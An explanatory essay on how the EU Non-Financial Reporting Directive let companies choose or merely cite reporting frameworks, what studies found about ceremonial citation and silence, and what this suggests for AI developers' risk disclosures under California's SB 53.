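# Free choice of reporting frameworks under the EU Non-Financial Reporting Directive, and what it suggests for mandatory AI safety disclosure

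## What the directive required and what it left to companies

The Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD, Directive 2014/95/EU) is a European Union law under which large companies had to report each year on their effects on society and the environment. A directive binds member states, which must write its contents into national law and may often go further. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, adopted this one in October 2014. Member states had until 6 December 2016 to write it into national law, and all of them did, according to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*. Companies published their first reports under these laws in 2018, covering the 2017 financial year. A successor with common mandatory standards, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), began to take over in 2024, according to *Scope of application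 of the CSRD* by the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator.

The introductory recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/95/EU* (2014) refer to Parliament's earlier call for "high flexibility of action", because companies differ in what they do about social and environmental matters. Parliament had also asked for enough comparability to serve investors and other readers. These two aims are hard to reconcile in the choice of a reporting framework, an outside set of guidelines or standards for what a company should report or how it should behave. The directive left that choice to companies.

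### Who had to report, and on what

The reporting duty applied to large public-interest companies with more than 500 employees on average over the year. Public-interest companies are banks, insurers, companies with securities on a regulated EU market, and any others that a member state designates. "Large" meant exceeding at least two of three thresholds: €20 million in total assets, €40 million in turnover and 250 employees. A parent company reported for its whole group, so its subsidiaries did not have to report separately.

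These terms covered about 2,000 companies. Many governments set broader rules, and the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the CSRD proposal estimates that about 11,700 companies were in scope once national laws are counted. *Study on the Non-Financial Reporting Directive* (De Groen, Alcidi and colleagues, 2021) gives similar figures, with about 2,000 companies under the directive itself and roughly 10,000 more under broader national rules. It estimates that another 9,000 or so reported without any legal duty. According to CSR Europe and GRI's country-by-country survey, *Member State Implementation of Directive 2014/95/EU* (2017), Denmark extended the full duty to all large companies from 2018, and Greece required even firms with little more than ten employees to report on environmental and employee matters.

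Each company had to publish a non-financial statement, either in its management report (the directors' account of the year, which accompanies the financial statements) or, where national law allowed, in a separate document. The statement had to cover at least four matters: the environment, social and employee matters, human rights, and corruption and bribery. It had five headings:

- the business model, in brief;
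- the company's policies on the four matters, including its due diligence, meaning the steps by which it looks for harm in its operations and supply chain and deals with it;
- the outcomes of those policies;
- the principal risks, including relevant risks from products and business relationships, and how the company manages them;
- non-financial performance indicators relevant to the business.

A company without a policy on one of the matters had to give a "clear and reasoned explanation". Member states could also let companies withhold information about impending developments or ongoing negotiations, in exceptional cases where publication would seriously damage their commercial position.

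Under these headings, companies had to report only what a reader needed to understand the company's development, performance, position and impact, and they judged for themselves what that was. The word "impact" was new, and it meant that a company had to cover its effects on the world as well as the world's effects on its business, a combination now known as double materiality. But the European Commission later acknowledged that the directive left "very considerable flexibility" over what to include, and that few member states had narrowed it.

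Recital 7 shows how loosely the directive specified the content of the statement. On the environment, the statement "should contain" details of current and foreseeable impacts and, "as appropriate", greenhouse gas emissions and water use. The recital uses "may" for details about employees and "could" for those about human rights and corruption. The directive made no particular indicator compulsory, so two cement makers could publish different environmental figures, calculated in different ways, and both comply.

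### The framework clause

A reporting framework could be one way to settle what the directive left open. Article 19a, on individual companies, and Article 29a, on groups, required member states to provide that companies "may rely on national, Union-based or international frameworks". A company that did so had to specify which ones.

The company's only obligation on frameworks is therefore conditional. Neither article requires it to pick one, so a report that names none is lawful under the directive. The rules on separate reports confirm this, since they apply to a report "whether or not relying on" a framework. The European Commission also said explicitly that companies did not have to use one.

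However, a company that based its report on a framework and did not say so was in breach. An outsider would seldom be able to tell, because a report that names no framework looks the same whether or not its drafters used one.

The clause also did not define "rely on" or set a minimum for how much of a framework a company had to use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on non-financial reporting* (2017) allowed companies to use a framework "partially or in full compliance". A company that used two indicators could name the same framework as a company that had applied all of it, and the directive did not require either to explain how much it had used. The Commission advised, but did not require, companies to state which framework they had used for which specific disclosures, which would have let readers match each framework to the relevant parts of the report.

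### The named guidelines

Recital 9 names seven examples of frameworks that companies could rely on, and they differ a good deal in kind.

| Named guideline | What it is | What a company does to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS) | The EU's voluntary environmental management scheme | Runs an environmental management system and publishes a statement that an accredited verifier has validated |
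| UN Global Compact | A UN initiative with ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption | Acts on the principles and reports its progress each year |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | Principles on the duty of states to protect human rights and the responsibility of companies to respect them | Looks for human rights harm, prevents it where it can and helps put right what it has caused |
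| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | Recommendations from governments on responsible business conduct | Meets expectations on employment, the environment, bribery and other subjects, disclosure among them |
| ISO 26000 | Guidance on social responsibility from the International Organization for Standardization | Builds social responsibility into its decisions; the guidance is not a basis for certification |
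| ILO Tripartite Declaration | Principles from the International Labour Organization, where governments, employers and workers all have a vote | Follows the principles on jobs, training, working conditions and labour relations |
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | Standards for sustainability reports | Publishes the disclosures and indicators that the standards specify |

Only GRI is mainly a standard for what to report. The Guiding Principles, the OECD Guidelines, ISO 26000 and the ILO Declaration are mainly about how to behave. A company could follow the whole ILO Declaration and still have no list of figures to publish. EMAS and the Global Compact combine the two, since participants make commitments about their conduct and also publish information regularly. In 2017, the European Commission similarly distinguished frameworks that deal only with disclosure from those that treat transparency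 as part of something broader. Its list of 21 sources has separate entries for the UN Guiding Principles and a reporting framework for them.

If a company names GRI as its framework, a reader can compare its report with the standard and see which disclosures are missing. The Guiding Principles concern what a company does in its factories and with its suppliers, so a report is only indirect evidence of whether the company follows them.

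The named guidelines also cover different subjects. EMAS covers the environment, and the ILO Declaration covers work. The Commission suggested the OECD Guidelines and ISO 26000 for corruption, for example, and the Guiding Principles, the OECD Guidelines and the ILO Declaration for human rights. A company that named only EMAS therefore cited no outside framework for three of the four matters. Recital 9 does not distinguish between the frameworks by subject, and its list ends with "other recognised international frameworks", so companies could also use ones it did not name.

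The Commission guidelines, from which these suggestions come, explain how to prepare a non-financial statement. In one of their examples, a bank may decide that the water its branches use is immaterial but that the social and environmental effects of the projects it finances are material. Article 2 of the directive required the Commission to write the guidelines by December 2016. They appeared in mid-2017, and a supplement on climate reporting followed in 2019. They are non-binding, and the Commission added that nobody should claim that a statement conforms with them. It also encouraged companies to use the directive's flexibility and referred them to outside frameworks for more structure. The Commission guidelines are separate from the seven frameworks named in recital 9, so a company that mentions them has not named any of the seven.

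### Auditors and stricter national rules

The directive required auditors to check whether the company had provided a non-financial statement, and recital 16 adds that they should "only" check this. EU accounting law ordinarily requires auditors to give an opinion on whether the management report is consistent with the accounts and meets legal requirements, but lawmakers exempted the non-financial statement from that rule. Some states still kept a consistency check, including Belgium and Denmark, according to CSR Europe and GRI.

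Member states could also require an independent provider to verify the content. Italy, Spain and France did so. In France, the requirement applied only to companies with more than 500 employees and over €100 million in turnover or assets, according to CSR Europe and GRI. Everywhere else, the directive gave no one a duty to check whether a company had followed the framework it named.

Most governments also left the framework clause as it was, but Spain changed it. The Jefatura del Estado's *Ley 11/2018* (2018), which carried the directive into Spanish law, repeats the examples of frameworks in recital 9 with some additions, but its preamble uses *deben basarse* ("must rely") where the directive uses "may". Companies had to name the framework they used for each matter, and their indicators had to follow GRI standards and the Commission's guidance in particular. A later text in the gazette of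 the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of the Spanish parliament, confirms that the law made reporting frameworks and independent verification compulsory.

Italy's decree, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Decreto Legislativo 30 dicembre 2016, n. 254* (2017), required a company to name its reporting standard and explain any change of standard from one year to the next. A company could use its own method if it described and justified it, but the decree defined such a method as one or more existing standards plus the company's additions, so no company could avoid outside standards altogether. The company's auditor, or a second auditor appointed for the purpose, also had to attest that the information conformed with both the decree and the chosen standard or method.

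CSR Europe and GRI found that a company in Denmark could comply with the national rules through a GRI report or the progress report it wrote for the Global Compact. This gave companies a practical reason to use one of these frameworks, although they remained free to choose another.

### Citing and applying

Outside the few states with stricter rules, a framework's name in a company's report is weak evidence of how the company used it. Citing a framework means stating in a report that the company relied on it, while applying a framework means doing and disclosing what it specifies. Ceremonial citation is citing a framework without applying it.

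Four invented clothing companies that all buy from the same region show the possible combinations. The guideline in each case is the UN Guiding Principles.

Alder cites the Guiding Principles in its report and also applies them. It investigated its suppliers for forced labour, found some, helped the workers recover their wages and published an account of the whole process.

Birch names the Guiding Principles in almost the same words, but this is ceremonial citation, because the company has only a general commitment to human rights and nobody there has examined any of its suppliers.

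Cedar's process is as thorough as Alder's and matches the Guiding Principles, but its report describes the process and the results without naming any framework. Cedar has broken the directive's rule on specifying frameworks if its staff relied on the Guiding Principles when they prepared the report, but not if they developed the process independently with local unions.

Elm names no framework and has no process. Its report gives a reasoned explanation of why it has no human rights policy, which is all the directive requires on that point. Readers at least know the company's position.

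An auditor who checked only that a statement existed would have passed all four companies. A researcher who counted framework names would group Alder with Birch and Cedar with Elm, although Alder and Cedar are the two that treat their suppliers' workers in much the same way. Figures on how many companies named a framework therefore measure only citation.

Real companies are rarely as clear-cut, because a company may apply a framework only in part. It may publish half the disclosures in a standard, or carry out due diligence on its largest suppliers and ignore the rest. Ceremonial citation also does not imply an intention to mislead. Birch's sentence may be left over from an earlier report, or may describe a sincere plan that never received a budget.

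Developers of advanced AI systems now have similar freedom. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish documents on how they assess and reduce severe risks, but lets them decide most of the content and which outside standards to use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models raises a related question. A developer could cite an outside standard as Alder did or as Birch did, and the two documents might look much alike.

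## How many companies named a framework, and what the figures show

In early 2013, about a year and a half before the EU adopted the directive, most of a sample of large European companies cited none of the guidelines it later named. This finding is often repeated as a description of reporting under the directive. The evidence for companies that reported under the directive points to wider use of frameworks, though much of that use was partial.

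### A count from before the directive

The statement most likely comes from a European Commission study of March 2013 on corporate social responsibility (CSR). The Commission's *Renewed EU strategy 2011-14 for Corporate Social Responsibility* (2011) had recommended five guidelines to large companies: the OECD Guidelines, the UN Global Compact, ISO 26000, the ILO Tripartite Declaration and the UN Guiding Principles. All five later appeared in recital 9. The Commission invited large companies to commit to taking account of these guidelines, and promised to monitor the commitments made by companies with more than 1,000 employees. The 2013 study was part of that monitoring.

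It covered 200 randomly selected companies of that size from ten member states, including Germany, France, Poland and the United Kingdom. The researchers looked for references on company websites and in annual and sustainability reports, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Global Compact & GRI Prefered Reporting Models* (2013). According to the main findings, reproduced by the Dutch sustainable business website Duurzaam Ondernemen, 68% of the companies mentioned CSR or an equivalent term, but only 40% referred to any internationally recognised CSR instrument. The phrase "most companies" presumably refers to the other 60%.

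The Global Compact was named most often, by 32% of the companies, followed by GRI at 31%. Only 3%, or about six of the 200 companies, referred to the Guiding Principles, and 2% to the ILO Declaration. A third referred to at least one of the Global Compact, the OECD Guidelines and ISO 26000. That is only one percentage point more than named the Global Compact, so hardly any company named the OECD Guidelines or ISO 26000 without also naming the Global Compact.

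The finding is sound for the companies it covered. A share of 40% in a random sample of 200 has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, so most companies in a second sample would very probably also have made no reference to a framework. The 40% includes companies that mentioned only instruments outside recital 9, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the share that named one of the guidelines in recital 9 was at most 40%, leaving aside EMAS, for which the findings give no figure.

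But the study cannot show how companies responded to the directive, because it came first. The press reported the study about a month before the European Commission published its impact assessment for the proposed directive on 17 April 2013. No framework clause then required companies to specify what they had relied on. The study also counted references of any kind, so a web page endorsing the Global Compact counted even if the company did not use the Compact to prepare a report. The Commission made clear that it was not examining whether any individual company met a guideline's expectations.

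The directive also applied to a different group of companies, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, and its threshold was 500 employees rather than 1,000. In the 2013 sample, companies with more than 10,000 employees were about three times as likely to refer to a guideline as those with 1,000 to 10,000, so including smaller companies would probably have lowered the overall share. Restricting the sample to listed companies might have raised it, since their investors ask for this kind of information.

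Newer figures for GRI vary with company size in the same way. A count announced by GRI (2026) covered almost 15,000 listed companies in 132 jurisdictions, all with revenue above $250 million. Morrison (2026) reports in *GRI Among Most Widely Used Sustainability Reporting* that 40% of them referred to GRI, and that these companies made up 62% of the total market value. GRI has also said that 82% of the world's 250 largest corporations use its standards.

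### The study of 1,000 companies

The main evidence on how often companies named a framework under the directive itself is the Alliance for Corporate Transparency's *2019 Research Report*, published in February 2020. The Alliance was a group of civil society organisations and experts led by Frank Bold, a public-interest law organisation. Between July and November 2019, researchers from Frank Bold and its technical partner, Sustentia, read reports by 1,000 companies from 11 sectors and every EU member state. The United Kingdom, then still a member, supplied the most companies, with 168. Nearly all of the 1,000 were large listed or financial companies that the directive covered.

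The researchers examined annual reports, sustainability reports and any documents clearly linked from them. Team leaders then re-examined the individual assessments, and the Alliance sent companies their results for comment and received feedback from 75.

The Alliance chose its sample to balance sectors and regions, not at random, so its percentages are only a rough guide to all companies under the directive. It also wanted to recommend changes to the law, and it acknowledged that most of its judgements about reporting quality were subjective. However, it published its assessments of individual companies, which let others check them. Recording which frameworks a report names also takes much less judgement than rating the report's quality.

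About 95% of the companies published non-financial information. The frameworks they cited most often were:

- GRI;
- the UN Global Compact;
- the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which UN members adopted in 2015, after the directive;
- the OECD Guidelines, which the Alliance counted together with OECD guidance on due diligence;
- CDP, a non-profit organisation that collects environmental data from companies;
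- the standards of the International Labour Organization.

No other framework appeared in more than 10% of reports. Only the reporting framework for the UN Guiding Principles came close.

Recital 9 does not mention the SDGs or CDP, although companies were free to use them. Three of the seven guidelines that the recital names did not reach 10% in the Alliance's count.

| Named guideline | Commission study, 2013 (200 companies) | Alliance study, 2019 (1,000 companies) |
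|---|---|---|
| GRI | 31% | Over 10% |
| UN Global Compact | 32% | Over 10% |
| OECD Guidelines | Under 31% | Over 10%, including OECD due diligence guidance |
| ILO Tripartite Declaration | 2% | Over 10% for ILO standards of all kinds |
| UN Guiding Principles | 3% | Just under 10% for their reporting framework |
| ISO 26000 | Under 31% | 10% or less |
| EMAS | No figure | 10% or less |

The two columns use different categories, so comparing them does not measure growth. For example, the Alliance's figure for the ILO covers all ILO standards, of which the Tripartite Declaration is only one. In 2013, ILO standards as a group were already among the most commonly cited, while the figure for the Declaration alone was 2%.

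The Alliance also had a separate category for the Commission guidelines, and it too stayed at or below 10%, two years after the guidelines were published. This low figure is only weak evidence that companies ignored the guidelines. The Commission did not want companies to claim conformity with them, so a company could follow them closely and see no reason to mention them.

The Alliance study does not establish whether most companies cited none of the named guidelines, because it counted each framework separately and one company may name several. For example, if four frameworks each appear in 30% of reports, the share of companies naming none could range from zero, if companies spread their choices, to 70%, if the same companies name all four.

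A company that names none of the seven frameworks may have named a different one. Richard Howitt, who negotiated the directive for the European Parliament and wrote the study's foreword, noted that companies were using national frameworks as much as international ones. The framework clause allowed this, but a researcher looking only for the seven would record no framework for a company that relied on a national code.

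Howitt reports that a majority of companies referred to the SDGs in only five member states: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Spain and Sweden. The British share, 34%, was the second lowest among the older member states. Some national samples were small, with 21 companies from Austria and 30 from Belgium. But the pattern resembles the one from 2013, when Danish, Spanish and Swedish companies referred to CSR guidelines more often than average and British, German, Polish and Czech companies less often. National habits that predate the directive probably explain part of the difference between countries.

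### How much of a standard companies used

De Groen and colleagues received survey responses from more than 200 companies and interviewed over 60 stakeholders for a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out for the European Commission. According to the Commission, most of the surveyed companies under the directive reported against several frameworks, at least to some extent, and GRI was the most common. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most companies used no framework, although companies that answer a survey on reporting are probably more interested in the subject than those that do not.

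The Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that about half of the companies under the directive used a reporting standard. It added that only a small minority of these companies applied a standard fully, and that most used standards selectively.

The Commission's figure of one half refers to detailed reporting standards, whereas most of the guidelines in recital 9 are principles of conduct. The figure therefore differs from the share of companies that cited one of those guidelines. A company that named only the Global Compact might be counted as using no standard. A company that used the standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, an American body, would be counted as using one, even if it named none of the seven guidelines.

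When it estimated the cost of common EU standards, the Commission assumed that the half of companies that used standards already reported in comparable detail, so it expected the additional cost to be modest. This assumption and the Commission's view that few companies applied a standard fully can both be true if companies published much of what a standard specifies and left out the rest. A company may leave out disclosures because they have little to do with its business, as water disclosures do for a software company, or because the figures would embarrass it. The Commission's estimate does not separate these two kinds of omission.

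In the same document, the Commission drew on the CEPS study to estimate that only around 20% of large limited liability companies in the EU comprehensively applied recognised reporting standards. This group is much larger than the one covered by the directive, because it includes large unlisted companies that had no duty to report. The Commission estimated that only about 25% of these other large companies published non-financial information voluntarily. The 20% figure is therefore low partly because many companies did not report at all.

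The comprehensive application rate is a share of all companies, not just those that cited a standard. Suppose that, of 100 large companies, 55 publish nothing, 25 publish a report without naming a standard, and 20 name a standard and apply all of it. The rate is 20%, and none of the citations are ceremonial. If 25 of the other 80 companies named the standard but ignored it, the rate would still be 20%.

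Companies in the survey also judged their own reports generously. Around half of the respondents said they reported on all the matters in the directive to the full extent, and nearly a third said to a high extent. Only 1% to 3% said they reported nothing on one of them. Researchers in the Alliance study, who assessed companies' reports themselves, found far less reporting, though the study did not cover the same companies.

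### Policies, targets and outcomes

Howitt writes in the foreword to the Alliance's study that 82% of companies had climate change policies, 35% had climate targets and 28% reported on outcomes. The body of the study defines these figures more narrowly.

The Alliance found that 82.2% of companies described a climate policy or commitment of any kind, and 34.5% had a policy that set out specific issues and objectives. An objective could be an activity, such as introducing a management system. The Alliance counted climate targets separately and found them at 36.2% of companies. It accepted only targets for a company's main effects on the climate, so a bank's target for the electricity in its offices did not count. Only 13.9% of companies disclosed a target that was science-based or aligned with the Paris Agreement.

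The third figure, 27.7%, is the share of companies that reported the outcomes of their climate policies against the targets in those policies. A much larger share, 71%, described some outcome, but readers could compare results with a stated aim only for the smaller group.

The gap was wider on human rights. Over 80% of companies described a policy, but only 22.2% described their due diligence, which the directive mentions and which is central to the UN Guiding Principles. 6.9% of companies committed to providing remedy to people they had harmed. On risks, 56.6% reported something, 19.4% described what they had done about their most serious risks, and 3.6% gave examples or indicators to show they were managing those risks effectively. On corruption, 88.1% described a policy and 18.3% explained how they assessed where corruption might occur.

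Some of these omissions are legitimate, because the Alliance drew its criteria partly from outside frameworks, and they often went further than the directive. A company that omitted a commitment to remedy fell short of the Guiding Principles but did not necessarily break the law. Missing descriptions of due diligence are harder to explain innocently, at least where a company had a process to describe.

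The Alliance's first round of research found a similar pattern in 105 energy, technology and health care companies. Over 90% expressed a commitment to human rights, and 36% described a due diligence system (Alliance for Corporate Transparency, 2018). A year later, fewer of the same companies reported specific climate issues and targets, and the number that gave no information on the general structure and risks of their supply chains had risen from 51 to 70. The Alliance had revised and simplified its method between rounds, which may explain some of the change. Even so, the figures don't show companies improving quickly with practice.

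Spain's 2018 law made frameworks compulsory, so Spain offers a partial test of whether requiring companies to use one improves their reports. The Alliance and Sustentia analysed reports by 67 Spanish companies, and the European Commission summarises the results. A larger share of Spanish companies than of other European companies stated commitments on matters such as climate change and human rights. But this gap mostly disappeared when the researchers counted only companies that reported the key issues and objectives of their policies. In both Spain and Europe generally, only about 10% of companies reported results that would let a reader judge progress towards the company's goals.

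Spanish companies disclosed some indicators specified in the national law much more often than the European average. For example, 72% published their gender pay gap, compared with 24% across Europe. This suggests that a precise legal requirement affected reports more than a general duty to rely on a framework. However, the comparison covers a single year, and Spanish companies already cited guidelines more often than average in 2013, so the law may not explain all the differences.

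### Silence and ceremonial citation

None of these percentages measures ceremonial citation, because totals for a whole sample do not show whether the companies that cited frameworks were the ones that published thin reports. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare what each company did and disclosed with the provisions of the framework it named.

Suppose that 300 of the Alliance's 1,000 companies had named GRI. The study found that 277 companies reported climate outcomes against their targets. If all 277 had named GRI, only 23 of the 300 would have failed to report such outcomes. If none of the 277 had, all 300 would have failed to. The totals would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether naming GRI is a sign of a substantial report.

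The human rights figures support a slightly firmer inference. More than 22% of companies described due diligence, but fewer than 10% named the reporting framework for the Guiding Principles, so at least 12% described due diligence without naming that framework. Some of these companies may resemble Cedar, the invented clothing company, which had a thorough process but cited no framework. Others may have named the OECD's due diligence guidance instead, or responded only to the directive's own disclosure requirement.

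Under the Guiding Principles, every company that causes harm should provide remedy. Close to 10% of companies named this framework, but only 6.9% committed to providing remedy, so some must have named it without making that commitment in their reports. The figures do not show whether these companies also neglected the rest of the Guiding Principles, or whether they provided remedy in practice.

Howitt describes a marked gap between what companies reported and their stated support for the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which issued recommendations on reporting climate risks. He also criticises companies that endorse the Paris Agreement or the SDGs without setting targets in line with them. He is describing ceremonial citation, and the low share of targets aligned with Paris is consistent with it. But the study does not report how many of the companies that endorsed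 the TCFD or the SDGs failed to follow them, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

Low citation is a different failure from ceremonial citation. If few companies name any guideline on an optional list, this shows that companies can ignore the list, but not that those who name one are insincere. Low citation also limits how common ceremonial citation can be. In the 2013 sample, 40% of companies referred to a guideline, so at most 40% could have done so ceremonially.

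The two failures also harm readers in different ways. When a company names no framework, an investor or a trade union has no outside standard to check the report against and will find it harder to compare with a competitor's. But they can see that the name is missing and ask the company about it. With a ceremonial citation, the company names a standard it has not met, and a reader who trusts the name may never look for the missing disclosures.

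If a government required every company to name a framework, some of the companies that had named none would probably begin to apply one, while others would only add a sentence to their reports. The citation rate would reach 100% either way, so the government could not tell from it whether companies had changed anything else.

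## The case that free choice produces citation without use

Critics of free choice argue that most companies allowed to pick their own framework will name one without applying it, or name none, because nobody rewards them for doing more. The argument draws on an older theory of how organisations behave, which does not assume that anyone means to deceive.

### Adopting the form and leaving the work alone

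*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposes that modern organisations have similar departments, policies and procedures partly because professions, governments and the public regard these structures as proper. The usual explanation was that the structures coordinate work efficiently, but earlier researchers had often found staff breaking the rules and managers failing to carry out decisions. A firm with the approved departments and programmes looks responsible and finds it easier to borrow money or attract investment, whether or not they improve its products.

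The approved structure's general rules often fit the specifics of daily work badly. If managers inspected the work closely, they would mainly create a public record of the mismatch. So organisations separate the structure from the work, a practice known in the theory as decoupling. They keep their goals vague, leave the details to professionals and collect little data on results. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals promise to treat patients and try to ignore information on how many they cure.

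Staff and outsiders keep this arrangement going by assuming that everyone else is doing their job and by overlooking signs to the contrary. Meyer and Rowan call this a "logic of confidence and good faith". It would explain how Birch, the invented clothing company, could honestly cite the UN Guiding Principles without examining any suppliers. The report's writers assume the buyers check the factories, and the buyers assume the sustainability team does.

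The theory applies less where outsiders can easily judge what an organisation produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, but they can't do the same with a high school graduate. A company's treatment of workers at a distant supplier is closer to the second case. But organisations and the people around them can redefine a product to make it easier or harder to judge, and a precise reporting indicator is one way to make it easier.

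### Companies that define their own compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed a related theory about legal duties in *Working Law* (2016), a book on American employers and civil rights law. A law forbids discrimination but does not say in detail what employers must do. Employers respond by hiring specialists, writing policies and setting up procedures. Courts need a way to judge compliance, so they begin to look for these policies and procedures, and eventually the employers' own practices shape what the law means. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of the book, summarises the result as employers adopting practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

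Another review, *Let's Talk* (2019), lists three conditions that Edelman associates with this outcome: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. It describes them as highly relevant to financial regulation. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found much the same in privacy law, according to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a paper on AI ethics work inside companies. Privacy rules were vague and mostly about process, so companies' lawyers, consultants and compliance staff were the first to decide what the rules meant.

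The directive met the first two conditions, since it set general duties and no compulsory indicators. By requiring only a minimal check by auditors, it also came close to treating form as compliance. But European regulators did not accept the companies' view of what the law meant. Although nearly all the companies in the CEPS survey said they reported as the directive required, the European Commission concluded in 2021 that the rules had failed and proposed common standards.

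### From a vague duty to an empty citation

The mechanism has four steps when applied to reporting frameworks. The law sets a general duty, so a company can satisfy it by doing very little. The law also accepts many frameworks, so a company can choose an undemanding one or apply only a small part of a demanding one. Because reports use different frameworks, readers cannot easily tell which companies have applied the framework they cite. Finally, readers respond to the framework's name, so a company gains hardly more by applying a framework than by only citing it.

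Suppose, using invented figures, that a reputation for following the Guiding Principles earns Birch €500,000 of profit a year, and that actually following them costs €300,000. If Birch cites the principles without applying them, there is a 2% chance each year that a journalist or trade union exposes it, at a cost of €4 million. The expected loss is €80,000 a year.

| What Birch does | Expected yearly gain |
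|---|---|
| Cites and applies the principles | €200,000 |
| Cites them without applying them | €420,000 |
| Does neither | €0 |

Ceremonial citation pays best until the chance of exposure reaches 7.5%, when the expected loss equals the €300,000 that Birch saves. If readers care so little about frameworks that the reputation is worth only €50,000, both kinds of citation lose money and Birch does best by naming nothing. The same reasoning can therefore explain both silence and ceremonial citation, depending on how much readers value the name and how likely they are to check it.

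### The regulators' diagnosis

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission blamed both the market and the directive. Once a company has published information, anyone can use it without paying, so companies supply less than readers want. The market had produced numerous frameworks but had led few companies to apply any of them in full. The Commission gave the example of the widely respected recommendations from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. Disclosure in line with them rose by an average of only six percentage points between 2017 and 2019.

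The Commission listed "flexibility and lack of granularity" among the directive's own faults, along with its narrow scope, the weak role of auditors, the option to publish separate reports and poor enforcement. It also linked poor enforcement to flexibility, since a regulator has trouble proving that a company broke a rule written in general terms.

Readers complained most about the difficulty of comparing companies. In the Commission's 2020 consultation, 84% of those who used the reports called limited comparability a problem and 3% said it was not. Consultations tend to attract people with complaints, but the difficulty is real. An analysis by Sakis Kotsantonis and George Serafeim, cited by the Commission, found companies reporting employee health and safety data in 20 different ways. The same group of companies could look quite different depending on which method a reader used.

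The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national securities regulators, reached a similar conclusion after those regulators examined the first reports under the directive, from 70 companies in 24 countries. Of these companies, 97% described their business model and 77% described policies on all the required matters, but many left out some or all of the details of their due diligence and the outcomes of their policies. In 27% of the statements, at least part of the text was boilerplate, so general that it could have come from almost any company. Only 3% of companies that omitted a policy explained why, so the candid explanation from Elm, the invented company with no human rights policy, would have been unusual.

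ESMA concluded that reports would have been more comparable, and the rules more effective, if the directive had accepted "a single set of standards". It had taken this view provisionally in response to an earlier Commission consultation, and said the examinations strongly supported it. It also objected to the "optionality" of the rules, including the choice of framework, because regulators in different countries could not supervise such varied reports consistently.

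Regulators rarely penalised poor reports. During 2018 they examined 819 non-financial statements, but for 434 of them they checked only that the statement existed. They took 20 formal actions, requiring a correction in the company's next statement in 17 cases and a public correction in three. In the same year, about a third of their examinations of financial statements led to action, according to ESMA. This difference fits the claim that general rules are hard to enforce, but it may also reflect leniency, since regulators mostly chose to recommend improvements in the first year.

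These findings show that many reports were vague and hard to compare. They are weaker evidence that free choice of framework was the cause, because neither body compared similar companies with and without a mandatory framework. The Commission contrasted the directive with financial reporting, where mandatory common standards give readers far fewer problems. But financial reports also have stricter audits and closer supervision, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the standards. ESMA also found a good deal of boilerplate in the 2017 financial statements, where companies described how new accounting standards would affect them, even though those companies had no choice of standard.

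### The argument applied to AI developers

Researchers have applied the theory to AI. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics*, AI policy is clearly subject to legal endogeneity. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies create committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator without materially changing their practices or the risks. It cites Edelman and Waldman for evidence that this happens in other fields.

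Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the most direct version of the argument against SB 53. Its November 2025 brief calls the law a good first step but opposes using it as the model for a federal law. The group argues that SB 53 would not stop a large AI company from stating that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

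The text of the law largely supports the first claim. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters, including risk thresholds, mitigations and the use of outside standards, but sets no minimum for any of them. Before releasing a model, the developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, so a developer whose framework provides for none has nothing to summarise. However, the law also requires the developer to "implement" its framework, and a court could decide that a page announcing no approach is not a framework.

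The second claim is right in substance but omits a condition. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Giving its reasons in public may embarrass the developer, but the Code sets no test that the justification has to pass, and no official has to approve the change.

The company in the brief resembles Elm more than Birch, because it admits that it does nothing. A developer that named the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US government standard, and then ignored it would be closer to Birch. SB 53 makes this riskier than it was under the directive, since developers must comply with their own frameworks and must not make materially false statements about doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the law holds companies to their commitments but objects that nobody systematically checks, so enforcement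 depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A developer that behaved like Birch may therefore face a larger penalty than Birch did, but its chance of exposure remains small.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is harsher, scoring SB 53 against ten principles for AI governance and concluding that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is a little unfair, because developers must also publish summaries of their assessment results. But the analysis is correct that the law requires no independent audit, so the public must rely on developers' own accounts of their intentions and results.

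### The premises and the main objections

Put as an argument, the case against free choice has three premises:

1. When companies may choose their framework, few apply any framework in full.
2. The reason is that organisations adopt approved forms to gain acceptance and keep them apart from their work.
3. Readers cannot tell which companies have applied a framework, so the market does not correct the problem.

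If all three hold, a law that lets companies choose their reporting framework will lead them to cite respectable standards but change little about what they do, in AI as in other industries.

The evidence for the first premise is largely what companies wrote, and a company may apply a framework without citing it. Treating every report that cites no framework as a failure will therefore overstate the problem.

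This objection is stronger for frameworks about conduct, such as the Guiding Principles, than for GRI, because a company that leaves out half of GRI's disclosures has not applied that half. It also does not excuse a company that cites a framework without applying it.

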